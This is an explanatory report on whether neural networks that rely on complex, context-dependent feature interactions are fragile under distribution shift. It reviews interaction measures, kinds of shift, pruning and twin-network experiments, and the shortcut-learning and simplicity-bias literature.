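# Does reliance on complex, context-dependent feature interactions make a model fragile under distribution shift?

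## Feature interactions, context and distribution shift

A machine-learning model computes an output from inputs, such as the price of a house from its size and location. The model uses a *feature interaction* when the effect of one input on the output depends on other inputs. Size and location interact in the house-price model if an extra room adds more to the price in a city centre than in a village.

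People rarely use a model on data exactly like its training data. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*, which often lowers accuracy. The question here is whether models that rely on complex interactions, in which many inputs act together and their effect depends on context, lose more accuracy under such shifts than models that rely on simple ones.

Some researchers argue that relying on complex interactions makes a model fragile under distribution shift. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* that networks steered towards simple interactions generalise better and resist attack better than networks steered towards complex ones. Others attribute fragility to simple features, arguing that networks learn whatever easy cue predicts the label in training, and that such cues are often the ones that fail later. A third group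 argues that robustness depends on whether the relation between a feature and the label stays the same from training to use, regardless of complexity. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) formalise this condition and treat it as what makes generalisation under shift possible.

Each answer can be right about some data. But part of the disagreement arises because papers use terms differently, especially "order" and "robustness".

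### Measuring an interaction

Take a trained model and a single input to it, say one sentence, and treat each word as a separate part. Hide some of the words and record the output. Write v(S) for the output when the model sees only the parts in the set S, and v(nothing) for the output when it sees none. The interaction between parts i and j is then

v(i, j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(nothing).

This is a second difference. It can be regrouped as [v(i, j) − v(j)] − [v(i) − v(nothing)], which is the effect of showing i when j is already visible, minus the effect of showing i alone. If showing i has the same effect in both cases, the result is zero. In an *additive model*, whose output is a sum of functions of single inputs, it is zero for every pair.

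v depends on two implicit choices, one of which is the scale of the output. Suppose each of two cues adds 2 to a classifier's log-odds, starting from 0. The cues don't interact on the log-odds scale. But the same model's probabilities are 0.50 with neither cue, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.98 with both, which gives a second difference of about −0.28. A result about interactions on one scale may therefore not hold on another. Deng and colleagues suggest the log-odds of the correct class as one suitable output for image classifiers.

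The other choice is how to hide an input. Deng and colleagues typically replace a hidden variable with its average value, while work on language usually replaces a hidden word with a placeholder. A sentence with half its words blanked out is not ordinary text, so the formula may partly measure the model's response to blanks, and no choice of filler rules this out entirely.

### "Not good" and "not just good"

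A hypothetical sentiment model shows why context matters. It scores praise as positive and complaints as negative, and its input contains up to three words: "not", "just" and "good".

| Words shown besides "just" | Score with "just" hidden | Score with "just" shown |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 2 | 2 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "not" and "good" | −2 | 3 |
| **Interaction of "not" and "good"** | **−3.5** | **+1.5** |

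With "just" hidden, the interaction is −2 − 2 + 0.5 + 0 = −3.5, because "not" turns praise into complaint. With "just" shown, it is 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0 = +1.5, because "not just good" implies something better than good. The interaction between "not" and "good" therefore changes sign with context.

The difference between the two values, 1.5 − (−3.5) = 5, is the *third-order* interaction of all three words. Each higher-order interaction is likewise the interaction one order lower with the added input present, minus the same interaction with that input absent. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) lists this rule among the basic properties of the measure.

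The interactions computed this way for every set of words add up to the whole output. Here "good" contributes 2 alone, "not" contributes −0.5, the pair "not" and "good" contributes −3.5, the triple contributes 5, and every other term is zero. These sum to 3, the score for "not just good". Hiding "just" removes every term containing it, which leaves −2. Methods that give each word a single score lose this structure. The Shapley value, a popular one from game theory, splits each interaction equally among its words, so it would give "just" about 1.67 here, although "just" alone contributes nothing.

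Real models behave similarly. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) gave the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to a language model trained to judge film reviews. "Never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative effect alone, but together they had a strongly positive one. The full sentence scored +0.98, and masking "never" lowered the score to −0.96.

An input with n parts has 2ⁿ possible interactions, about a million for twenty words, but most are close to zero. In three tasks with about twenty inputs each (breast cancer diagnosis, sentiment and multiple-choice questions), Kang and colleagues could reconstruct the model's outputs almost perfectly from a few thousand terms, and the terms joining few inputs contributed most. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) used a related decomposition that scales to about a thousand inputs and found that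 the important terms usually joined fewer than five. So if complexity means the number of inputs joined, even a "complex" interaction tends in practice to involve only a handful of words.

### Two meanings of "order"

In the example, "order" meant the number of inputs that must act together to produce an effect, so "good" alone is first order, "not" with "good" is second order, and the triple is third order. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) use the word this way in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. The degree of a polynomial term can match its order, as with x₁x₂x₃, where both are 3, but x₁² has degree 2 and is not an interaction because it contains only one input. In a model built as a sum, the *arity* of a term is the number of inputs it takes. The "generalised additive models" of statistics often include terms of arity two, and those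 versions are not strictly additive.

Deng and colleagues use "order" differently. They always measure the interaction between a pair of inputs, and "order" is the number of other inputs left visible during the measurement. *Context size* is a clearer name for it. The interaction between "not" and "good" is −3.5 at context size 0 and +1.5 at context size 1. Longer inputs have many contexts of each size, and the measure averages over them.

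Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, set out this measure and noted that it mixes several effects. With two context words a and b visible, the interaction of i and j contains the joint effect of i and j, that of i, j and a, that of i, j and b, and that of all four. The +1.5 above combines −3.5 from the pair with 5 from the triple. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues also defined a "purified" version that keeps only the part requiring a given number of context inputs. In the example, this version gives 5.

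The two meanings can give completely different descriptions of the same model. Suppose a model's terms never combine more than two inputs. The interaction between any pair then has the same size whether none or nearly all of the other inputs are visible. Under the context-size convention, this model's "high-order" interactions are exactly as strong as its "low-order" ones, while under the other convention it has no interactions above second order. A strong interaction at large context size therefore does not by itself show that many inputs are acting together. Evidence that small-context interactions are safer also does not automatically apply to interactions with few members, and the case for fragility draws on evidence about both kinds. From here on, *order* means the number of inputs acting together, not context size.

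### Two kinds of shift

Suppose a courier firm trains a model to predict delivery times, using records that cover short trips in all weathers but long trips only in summer. In January, the firm sends vans on long trips through snow. Distance and weather affect delivery times as they did before, but the training data has no examples of that combination. This is a *coverage shift*, in which test inputs come from regions of the input space or combinations of features that training lacked, while the relation between inputs and label stays the same.

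Suppose a filter for fraudulent e-mail is trained on data in which nearly every message with a bank's logo came from the bank. Fraudsters then start copying the logo. Messages with the logo still resemble the training data, but the logo is no longer good evidence that the bank sent them. This is a *correlation shift*, in which a relation between a feature and the label weakens, vanishes or reverses.

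The pair of terms was in use by the time of *DecAug* (2020), which speaks of "diversity shift" for coverage shift. Ye and colleagues then gave both a formula. They separate the features that determine the label from all the rest, and write p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution. Among the rest, some features z occur in only one of the two data sets, and coverage shift is the total difference in their frequency, ½∫|p(z) − q(z)|dz. Other features occur in both, and for these the authors compare how often each label y accompanies the feature:

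½∫√(p(z)q(z)) Σ|p(y|z) − q(y|z)|dz,

with the sum running over labels. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either data set. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1.

A test on handwritten digits shows that the formulas distinguish correlation shift from coverage shift. Ye and colleagues coloured the digits red or green and set the correlation between colour and label at 0.1 in training. When they raised it to 0.9 in the test data, the estimated correlation shift was 0.67 and the coverage shift was zero. When they kept it at 0.1 but added blue, a colour absent from training, the estimated correlation shift was zero and the coverage shift was 0.93. The results were less clear-cut on real data, where ImageNet-V2, a second test set for the ImageNet photograph collection, showed a noticeable correlation shift even though it looks almost identical to the original.

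Ye and colleagues' definition of coverage assumes that the features which determine the label appear in both data sets. Only incidental features can then be missing, and a model that doesn't use them is safe. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for a harder problem. Its example is a surface, the product of two cosines, with a large patch removed from the training data and kept for the test. Both inputs matter everywhere, so leaving one out doesn't help, and the model has to predict the shape of the surface inside the patch. The courier's problem is of this second kind, where the form of a model's interactions directly affects its predictions.

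Image corruption (noise, blur, fog, heavy compression) is close to coverage shift, because it changes the pixels but not the correct label. This holds only if the model hasn't already seen similar corruption in training. The standard test, ImageNet-C, applies fifteen types of corruption at five strengths to photographs from ImageNet. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections gathered from the web already contain many blurred and compressed images, so most of ImageNet-C is no longer a shift for models trained on them. For those models, the test can measure memory instead of robustness. Corruption can also be partly a correlation shift. If noise wipes out the texture of fur, for example, the absence of that texture is no longer good evidence against a cat.

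Corruptions also differ from *adversarial perturbations*, which are small changes designed to fool a particular model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions chosen without regard to the model, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst change within a small size limit. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and researchers do not always specify which one they mean by "robust".

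A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in training data but not under the shifts that matter, such as the bank's logo. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple predictive features and neglect more complex ones. A shortcut need not be simple, however. The logo is a first-order cue, but a filter could also rely on an accidental pairing of the logo with a certain time of day, and that shortcut would be an interaction. A dependable signal can also be an interaction. For example, checking whether the sender's address matches the bank named in the message requires both the address and the name.

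### Three measurements

Studies of fragility report at least three different quantities. The *generalisation gap*, which involves no shift, is performance on the training data minus performance on new data from the same distribution. A large gap is the usual sign of overfitting. The *shift drop* is performance on the original distribution minus performance on the shifted one. The third quantity is accuracy after the shift. Models can rank in opposite orders depending on which quantity is used, as these invented percentages show.

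| Model | Training data | New data, same distribution | Shifted data | Generalisation gap | Shift drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 93 | 78 | 6 | 15 |
| B | 90 | 87 | 76 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 66 | 65 | 61 | 1 | 4 |

Model C has the smallest gap and the smallest drop, but it is the worst of the three after the shift, 17 points behind A. A is the best choice for the shifted conditions. In the extreme case, a model that ignores its input and always returns the same answer has zero drop if the mix of labels stays constant.

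Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real models when they compared AlexNet, an early image network, with later ones such as ResNet-50. On clean photographs, AlexNet was wrong 43.5% of the time and ResNet-50 23.9%, or 55% as often. On corrupted images, ResNet-50 made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet on average, so its relative advantage was smaller. When Hendrycks and Dietterich scored the networks by how much corruption added to their errors, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets, and possibly a slight decline.

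Dimitriadis and colleagues report smaller cases of the same thing in tabular data. They compared a model built from smooth curves, in which each term uses one or two features, with LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. They scored both by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. Under a coverage shift on the "pole" data set, the curve model fell from 0.958 to 0.852 and LightGBM from 0.989 to 0.864. On "houses", the curve model fell from 0.810 to 0.568 and LightGBM from 0.839 to 0.573. Both times the curve model dropped less but still had the lower score after the shift. These two cases are not typical, since the curve model also finished ahead on 16 of the 22 data sets. But they show that the number of data sets on which a model drops less can differ from the number on which it predicts better.

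The drop in accuracy under shift is most informative when two models start with equal accuracy, because then the one that loses less also ends higher. Studies of interaction complexity often cannot assume equal starting accuracy. Deng and colleagues find that networks held to small-context interactions fit their training data less well than networks pushed towards large-context ones. A model that starts with lower accuracy has less to lose, so comparing models by drop alone will tend to favour it, whether or not its simplicity protects it from the shift.

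## The case that complex interactions are fragile

Much of the argument that complex interactions make models fragile comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, whose present and former members include Huiqi Deng and Qihan Ren. The group reasons that a network's output is a sum of interaction effects, so its success on new data depends on how many of those effects carry over. The group has therefore studied different kinds of interactions separately, sorting them by context size in one line of work and by order in another. In both, it concluded that simple interactions are more dependable than complex ones.

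### Small, middle and large contexts

For each pair of input variables, Deng and colleagues average the second difference described earlier over every context of a given size m. To describe a whole network, they take the absolute value of each pair's average, average these values over pairs and input samples, and divide the result by its mean across all context sizes.

This relative strength follows a U-shaped curve as m increases. It is high when fewer than about a tenth of the inputs are visible as context, lowest near one half, and high when more than about nine tenths are visible. Deng and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained on photographs, text, three-dimensional shapes and tables. It appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and lasted until training ended. Ordinary training thus produces strong large-context interactions, so if they are a weakness, most networks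 have it.

Deng and colleagues explain the dip by counting contexts. Cut an image of a bird into 12 patches and pick two of them. The other ten patches offer only one context of size 0 and one of size 10, but 252 of size 5. One of these half-complete views may show the tail and another mostly background, and each may pull the network's weights in a different direction during training. Assuming that these pulls average zero, Deng and colleagues derive the strength of the training signal at each context size. For n inputs it is proportional to

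(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m),

where C(n − 2, m) is the number of possible contexts of size m. The square root is the usual one for averages of unrelated quantities: the average of 252 unrelated pulls is about 16 times smaller than a typical single pull. The numerator reflects the lower weight that large contexts have in the output.

With 12 patches and a signal of 1 at size 0, the formula gives 0.03 at size 5 and 0.09 at size 10, which makes a lopsided U. To match the measured curves, Deng and colleagues replace n with a much smaller "effective" number of inputs, arguing that a network's features are highly redundant. Being free to choose that number makes a close match weaker support for the theory. Part of the dip may also come from the measure, which averages over contexts before taking the absolute value. Effects that vary in sign across contexts therefore cancel, and the middle sizes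 have the most contexts to average over.

### Steering a network towards one context size

To find out what large-context interactions do to a network, Deng and colleagues trained networks to favour or avoid them. Their tool compares two partly hidden copies of the same input. One copy shows a share r₁ of the patches, and the other shows the same patches plus more, up to a share r₂. Averaged over many random choices of patches, the comparison is

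Δu = v(larger copy) − (r₂/r₁) · v(smaller copy).

In an additive model that outputs zero for a blank image, the average output grows in proportion to the number of visible patches, so Δu is zero. Any nonzero Δu comes from interactions, mostly those with context sizes around the share r₁. Interactions with context sizes above r₂ contribute nothing.

Deng and colleagues then add one or both of two terms to the usual training loss. The first encourages the chosen context sizes by training the network to classify the input correctly from Δu alone. The second suppresses them by penalising confident classifications from Δu, which pushes the predicted probabilities towards being equal across classes. Neither term targets only the chosen sizes, because Δu also includes contexts smaller than r₁, though with less weight.

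They used these terms to build three kinds of network, which they call low-, mid- and high-order and this report calls small-, mid- and large-context. The small-context network suppresses the range from 0.7 to 1, the mid-context network encourages 0.3 to 0.7, and the large-context network suppresses 0 to 0.5. A normal network uses neither term. Measurements after training confirmed that each network's interactions had moved as intended.

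Deng and colleagues compared the networks on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, using two standard designs, AlexNet and VGG-16. They report the training loss, which is lower when predictions are better, and the gap between training and test loss, which together add up to the test loss.

| Data and design | Gap, small-context | Gap, normal | Gap, large-context | Test loss, small-context | Test loss, normal | Test loss, large-context |
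|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 0.384 | 0.580 | 0.761 | 0.477 | 0.584 | 0.765 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.396 | 0.507 | 0.614 | 0.455 | 0.509 | 0.616 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet | 1.66 | 2.76 | 2.88 | 1.85 | 2.78 | 2.91 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1.75 | 2.98 | 3.35 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 3.36 |

The small-context networks fit their training data less well. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, their training loss is 0.093, compared with 0.004 for the other two. But they also have the lowest test loss in all four comparisons, so poor fitting alone doesn't explain their advantage.

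The networks differ less in accuracy than in loss. In parallel experiments on tabular data, the large-context network fitted its training set almost perfectly while its loss on new data rose steeply, yet Deng and colleagues describe the final test accuracies of all the networks as "surprisingly close". Loss can rise without a matching fall in accuracy because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The large-context networks may make about as many mistakes as the others, but with more confidence.

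The differences are larger under attack. Deng and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a standard attack that changes the input in many small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error, while keeping the total change to each input value within a limit. The attack took 100 steps with a limit of 0.6 on census records, and 50 steps with a limit of 0.2 on a second tabular data set, Commercial. Each step had size 0.01. The table shows the percentage of attacked inputs that networks with five and eight layers still classified correctly.

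| Network | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercial, 5 layers | Commercial, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-context | 42.40 | 44.65 | 29.76 | 28.86 |
| Normal | 38.22 | 39.33 | 27.01 | 25.92 |
| Mid-context | 15.93 | 18.10 | 23.70 | 22.55 |
| Large-context | 7.31 | 2.02 | 22.00 | 20.58 |

The ranking is the same in every column, but the size of the effect varies widely. With eight layers, large-context networks do 37 points worse than normal ones on Census and about 5 points worse on Commercial. Suppressing large contexts improves on normal training by only 3 to 5 points. Normal networks also have strong large-context interactions, yet their Census results are much closer to those of the small-context networks than to those of the large-context ones. This suggests that a network is fragile mainly when it has little besides large-context interactions, unless the training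 terms changed something other than context size.

Large contexts also have a clear benefit. Deng and colleagues covered parts of images either at random, which breaks up an object's overall shape, or only around the edges, which preserves the central shape. The large-context networks did much better when the central shape was intact. The small-context networks did about equally well either way, and sometimes better with random covering, so they were apparently recognising objects from local details. Deng and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off in which large-context interactions help a network fit its data and use global structure, but also "make the model fragile".

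### Interactions that join many inputs

The other line of work measures how many inputs an interaction joins. It divides a network's output into AND interactions, which contribute only when all their inputs are visible, and OR interactions, which contribute when at least one input is visible. The interactions in the "not just good" example were all AND interactions. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) illustrate OR interactions with "the movie is disappointing and uninspiring", where either adjective is enough to signal a bad review.

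AND interactions alone could also describe the film review, but it would take more of them. Each adjective would have a negative effect, and the pair would need a positive effect to avoid counting the complaint twice. The group's method divides the output between the two kinds of interaction to minimize the sum of the absolute effects. The order of the interactions found in a network therefore depends partly on this choice of how to divide the output.

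The description is compact and accurate. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied it to image networks, language models and a network for three-dimensional shapes, usually with ten inputs at a time. Of about two thousand possible effects, between 10 and 79 were strong on average, depending on the model. The 100 strongest reproduced the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.997) for every way of hiding inputs. Many interactions also recur across examples. In photographs of people wearing glasses, a list of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the strong ones in an average image. Partly because of this recurrence, the group treats interactions as patterns a network has learned, each of which may or may not hold on new data.

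### Why more inputs could mean more noise

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, give a mathematical reason to distrust high-order interactions. They consider only AND interactions, and begin by expanding the network's output as a Taylor series around the point where every input is hidden, meaning that each input xᵢ has its baseline value bᵢ. Each term is a constant multiplied by powers of the distances xᵢ − bᵢ. Hiding an input sets its distance to zero, which removes every term containing that input. The interaction of a set of inputs is therefore the sum of the terms that contain every input in the set and no others.

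Zhou and colleagues then add independent random noise εᵢ, with standard deviation δ, to each input. To simplify the algebra, they place every baseline at the same distance α from its input. Consider the simplest term for a set of s inputs, the plain product of their distances, and rescale it to equal 1 when there is no noise. With noise it becomes

(1 ± ε₁/α) · (1 ± ε₂/α) · … · (1 ± εₛ/α).

Each factor averages 1, and the factors are independent, so the product also averages 1 however many inputs it joins. But the square of each factor averages 1 + δ²/α². The variance of the product is therefore

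(1 + δ²/α²)ˢ − 1,

which grows with every input added. If the noise is half the distance to the baseline, the variance is 0.25 for one input, 0.95 for three and 2.81 for six. At sixth order the typical fluctuation, about 1.7, is larger than the effect itself. Terms with higher powers behave similarly. Zhou and colleagues argue that the terms belonging to one set tend to rise and fall together, so the variance of the whole interaction also grows roughly exponentially with its order.

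The variance grows much more slowly when the noise is small. With noise at a tenth of the distance, the variance is 0.010 for one input and 0.062 for six, nearly proportional to the number of inputs. The formula also compares terms rescaled to the same size. If the terms' coefficients shrink quickly as order rises, high-order interactions may add little noise to the output in practice.

To test the prediction, Zhou and colleagues added random noise to the inputs of trained networks and measured the interactions without rescaling them. Their variance again rose roughly exponentially with order. Some of this rise may come from the measure itself, because a sixth-order interaction is a sum of 64 outputs with alternating signs, and small irregularities in those outputs can add up to a large one.

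Three other experiments in the same paper point in the same direction:

- Under adversarial attack, high-order interactions reversed sign more often than low-order ones. An effect that had supported a class then counted against it.
- Networks trained with more wrong labels, up to 30% of the data, had stronger high-order interactions. Memorising arbitrary labels apparently requires combinations specific to a few examples.
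- A small network trained to detect whether a given set of inputs was fully switched on learned small sets directly. For large sets, it first learned a mixture of lower-order interactions and later had to unlearn them.

The last experiment shows that high-order interactions are hard to learn, but it could not test whether they fail on new data because the training set contained all 1,024 possible inputs.

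Zhou and colleagues also point out that an interaction's order doesn't measure how hard something is for a person to recognise. A large ball in a picture is as easy to recognise as a small one, but it covers more pixels, so a network that uses them all needs a higher-order interaction. Cutting the same picture into larger pieces would lower the order.

### Testing interactions on new data

Sensitivity to noise is at best indirect evidence about how a model behaves on new data. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who belong to the group themselves, write in *Towards the Three-Phase Dynamics of Generalization Power of a DNN* that the experiments with wrong labels and input noise "lack sufficient rigor" as support for the claim, because a proper test would have to check each interaction a network uses.

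To test whether interactions generalise, He and colleagues trained a second network, a twin, on the test set. They counted an interaction in the original network as generalisable if it was also strong in the twin and pushed the output in the same direction. They applied this method to image networks and language models, including a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. In most cases, the share of generalisable interactions fell as order rose.

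In 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the twin method to VGG-16 and found that more than 70% of the total effect of first-order interactions was generalisable, compared with 32.75% for sixth-order interactions. Interactions that supported the correct class also generalised better than those that opposed it (42.7% versus 31.6%). The "test set" was half of Tiny-ImageNet's training set, and the original network was trained on the other half, so the two networks saw different photographs from the same distribution.

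The fall from 70% to 33% is the most direct evidence that complex interactions generalise less well, though the exact figures depend on the method. He and colleagues acknowledge that a single twin may fail to learn a pattern that is present in the test data, and that no clear boundary separates generalisable interactions from the rest. Two networks that each use a handful of sets are also more likely to agree by chance on first-order interactions than on sixth-order ones, because ten inputs form only 10 sets of one but 210 sets of six.

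Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same counting in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* to explain where unreliable interactions come from. They propose that generalisable interactions become steadily rarer as order rises, while non-generalisable ones peak at middle orders. If noise spreads evenly over all possible subsets of ten inputs, most of it falls on subsets of about five, because there are 252 subsets of exactly five and only one of all ten. They added random noise to the weights of trained networks and, separately, adversarial perturbations to their inputs. In both cases the new interactions peaked at middle orders, as predicted.

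A fifth-order interaction may therefore be suspect mainly because it belongs to the largest group, where noise collects, and not because joining five inputs is unreliable in itself. Cheng and colleagues describe a general trend and say that it cannot show whether any particular interaction will generalise.

He et al. also tested how the non-generalisable interactions affect a network's predictions. They subtracted these interactions' effects from the outputs and recalculated the losses. The gap between training and test loss shrank considerably, which supports the claim that such interactions cause overfitting. But it shrank mainly because the training loss rose, while the test loss hardly changed. This means the interactions had improved the networks' fit to the training data without making them much worse on new data.

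### When complex interactions appear in training

If complex interactions cause overfitting, they should appear when overfitting begins. Zhang and colleagues tracked interactions through the training of seven networks on six data sets and described two phases. Before training, when the weights are random, middle-order interactions dominate. In the first phase, middle- and high-order interactions fade and low-order ones grow until the network uses almost nothing else. In the second phase, the network learns interactions of steadily higher order. The gap between training and test loss stays small throughout the first phase and widens rapidly soon after the second begins.

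Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, found the same phases in networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes, and explained them mathematically. In that explanation, as Cheng and colleagues use it, uncertainty in a network's weights and training data weakens high-order interactions the most, especially those whose effects cancel each other. High-order interactions can then return as the weights become less uncertain during training.

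He and colleagues later divided the second phase in two. At first the network still learns useful interactions alongside useless ones, and its test loss falls more and more slowly. Towards the end it learns almost only high-order interactions, and the test loss levels off or rises. They suggest using this change as a signal to stop training.

The timing fits Zhang and colleagues' argument, but it does not show that every complex interaction is harmful. They report that test accuracy keeps rising in the second phase, while the loss gap is already widening. Some of the more complex interactions learned then must help on new data, or at least not prevent other improvements.

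These phases are consistent with the U-shaped curve, which stayed much the same throughout training, because the curve describes context size and the phases describe order.

### Removing parts of a network

The group's most recent evidence comes from pruning, the removal of parameters to make a network smaller. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked why a network can lose many parameters without harm and then suddenly fail. They gradually pruned two image networks trained on CIFAR-10, without retraining, and recorded which interactions survived. They classed interactions of orders one to three as low-order and all others as high-order.

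| Stage of pruning | Accuracy | Low-order effects kept | High-order effects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | about 92% | 82% | 30% |
| Middle, by its end | about 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Late | about 10% | 10% | 1% |

The early stage ended when ResNet-56 had lost 14.6% of its parameters and VGG-19 had lost 59.8%. By then, most of the high-order effects had disappeared, but accuracy had not changed. Accuracy fell to chance level for ten classes only when the low-order effects disappeared too.

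Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten larger models, four of them language models, which they pruned by removing single blocks or a small share of the internal features. Harmless pruning left about 70% of low-order interactions in place, while harmful pruning left about 40%. Only 10% to 15% of high-order interactions survived in both cases, so the loss of low-order interactions is what distinguished harmful pruning. But pruning changes many things in a network at once, so this association does not establish Li and colleagues' stronger claim that losing low-order interactions is the "direct cause" of the damage.

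High-order effects can disappear harmlessly because they largely cancel. In the early stage, the positive and negative effects lost to pruning offset each other by 96%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that high-order interactions are mostly noise. The cancellation also complicates the case for fragility, because if the effects cancel, the network's output hardly depends on them. A network that contains many complex interactions may therefore not rely on them much. They would become a problem on inputs where they don't cancel, which the pruning experiments did not examine.

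In the pruning study, Li and colleagues also report that low-order interactions generalise better, but they used a looser standard than the twin test. Retraining large models on test data was impractical, so they compared each model with a different, independently trained one, such as an image network of another design. An interaction that two models share may reflect something true about the world, or only something common to their training data.

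A follow-up experiment used pairs of networks trained together, with a penalty on interactions that appeared in only one of the two. These networks kept their accuracy under heavier pruning than networks trained in the usual way. However, the penalty applied to unshared interactions of any order, so the gain in robustness can't be attributed specifically to discouraging complex ones.

### From fragile interactions to fragile models

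The group infers a whole model's reliability from the properties of its individual interactions. Complex interactions are more sensitive to noise, appear as overfitting begins and recur less often in a second network. Since a model's output is the sum of all its interactions, a model that draws more of its output from complex ones should be less reliable. Deng and colleagues provide the main direct test of this inference with their steered networks, in which they vary the interactions and measure the behaviour of the whole model. However, they vary context size, whereas most of the evidence about individual interactions concerns order.

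Nearly all the tests of generalisation use new data from the training distribution, and the other experiments use noise, adversarial attacks or pruning. Zhou and colleagues address distribution shift only in a brief remark that an unusual sample will contain some non-generalisable interactions. The twin test could not detect a shortcut that holds throughout a data set, such as the bank's logo in the e-mail example, because both networks would learn it and it would count as a generalisable first-order interaction.

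## The case that simple features are the fragile ones

A shortcut such as the bank's logo does not widen the generalisation gap, because it works on any data that resembles the training data. On the shortcut-learning view, many failures under shift occur because networks rely on an easy cue and neglect more complex evidence that would have stayed reliable.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave this view its first general statement, bringing together failures that researchers had studied under separate names. One network recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Another detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals in its training data, but surprisingly badly in X-rays from other hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the X-ray, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there.

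Geirhos and colleagues distinguish overfitted rules, which fail even on new data from the training distribution, from shortcuts, which fail only when the distribution shifts. Most of the evidence against complex interactions comes from tests on the training distribution, so it cannot show whether shortcuts are simple or complex.

They illustrate this with a small data set of stars and moons. Stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart by shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and nothing in the training data favoured shape. A three-layer network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance on images where position no longer matched the label.

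### Networks that ignored half of each image

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that when several rules fit the data, a network learns the simplest one. They built data sets in which every feature predicts the label but some are harder to use. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature.

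The simplest feature is linear. Positive examples lie above 0.1 and negative ones below −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In a "five-slab" feature, the two classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. A seven-slab feature needs six. One data set combined a linear feature with 49 five-slab features, and another combined a five-slab feature with 49 seven-slab ones.

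Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values across examples, which removed its relation to the label. They scored how well the outputs separated the classes afterward, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. The score fell to about 0.5 when they shuffled the simplest feature, but stayed at 1.00 when they shuffled all the other features at once, even when there were 249 of them. The networks used the five-slab feature when it was the simplest one available and ignored it when a linear one was present. They could also learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy on them once Shah and colleagues removed the simplest one.

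*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) explains why networks favor the simple feature. Each training example pushes the network's weights a little. With a linear feature, the pushes all go the same way. A three-slab feature has one class in the middle and the other on both sides, so the pushes from the left and right bands largely cancel and the weight hardly grows. For networks with one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues proved that the weights on the linear feature end up larger than those on the slab feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. Deng and colleagues use a similar cancellation to explain why networks learn so little from middle-sized contexts.

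The best-known experiment in the paper uses images that have a handwritten digit from MNIST on top and a photograph from CIFAR-10 below. Zeros always come with cars, and ones with trucks. Either half is enough to predict the label almost perfectly, and a GoogLeNet network reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. Shah and colleagues trained four standard networks on the joined images, and all four reached 100% by using only the digit. The networks' outputs no longer had any relation to the label when the researchers randomised the digits, but stayed essentially the same when they randomised the photographs.

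Two common remedies did not make the networks use the complex features. One was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several independently trained networks, but every member picked the same simple feature. The other was adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an attack has altered. This made the networks somewhat harder to attack, because they combined several simple features.

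Relying on one feature also makes a model easier to attack. Shah and colleagues looked for a single small change that would fool a network on many joined images, and 99.3% of the change fell on the digit. A classifier that averaged separate decisions from all the features would be harder to fool, because an attacker would have to alter many of them.

Simplicity bias can reduce accuracy without any shift. In another data set, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each seven-slab feature predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple shortcut and scored about 95% on new data. They scored 98% to 100% on their training data, so they had apparently overfitted by memorising many of the exceptions instead of learning the seven-slab features.

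A slab feature is a function of one input, however many times the label alternates, so it is not complex in the sense of having many interacting inputs. The robust classifier that Shah and colleagues describe is also additive, since it averages one decision per feature. In the experiments, however, they also rotated the data, which spreads every feature over all the raw inputs. A model then needs interactions among raw inputs to use a slab, but not to use the linear feature.

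### Encoding a feature without relying on it

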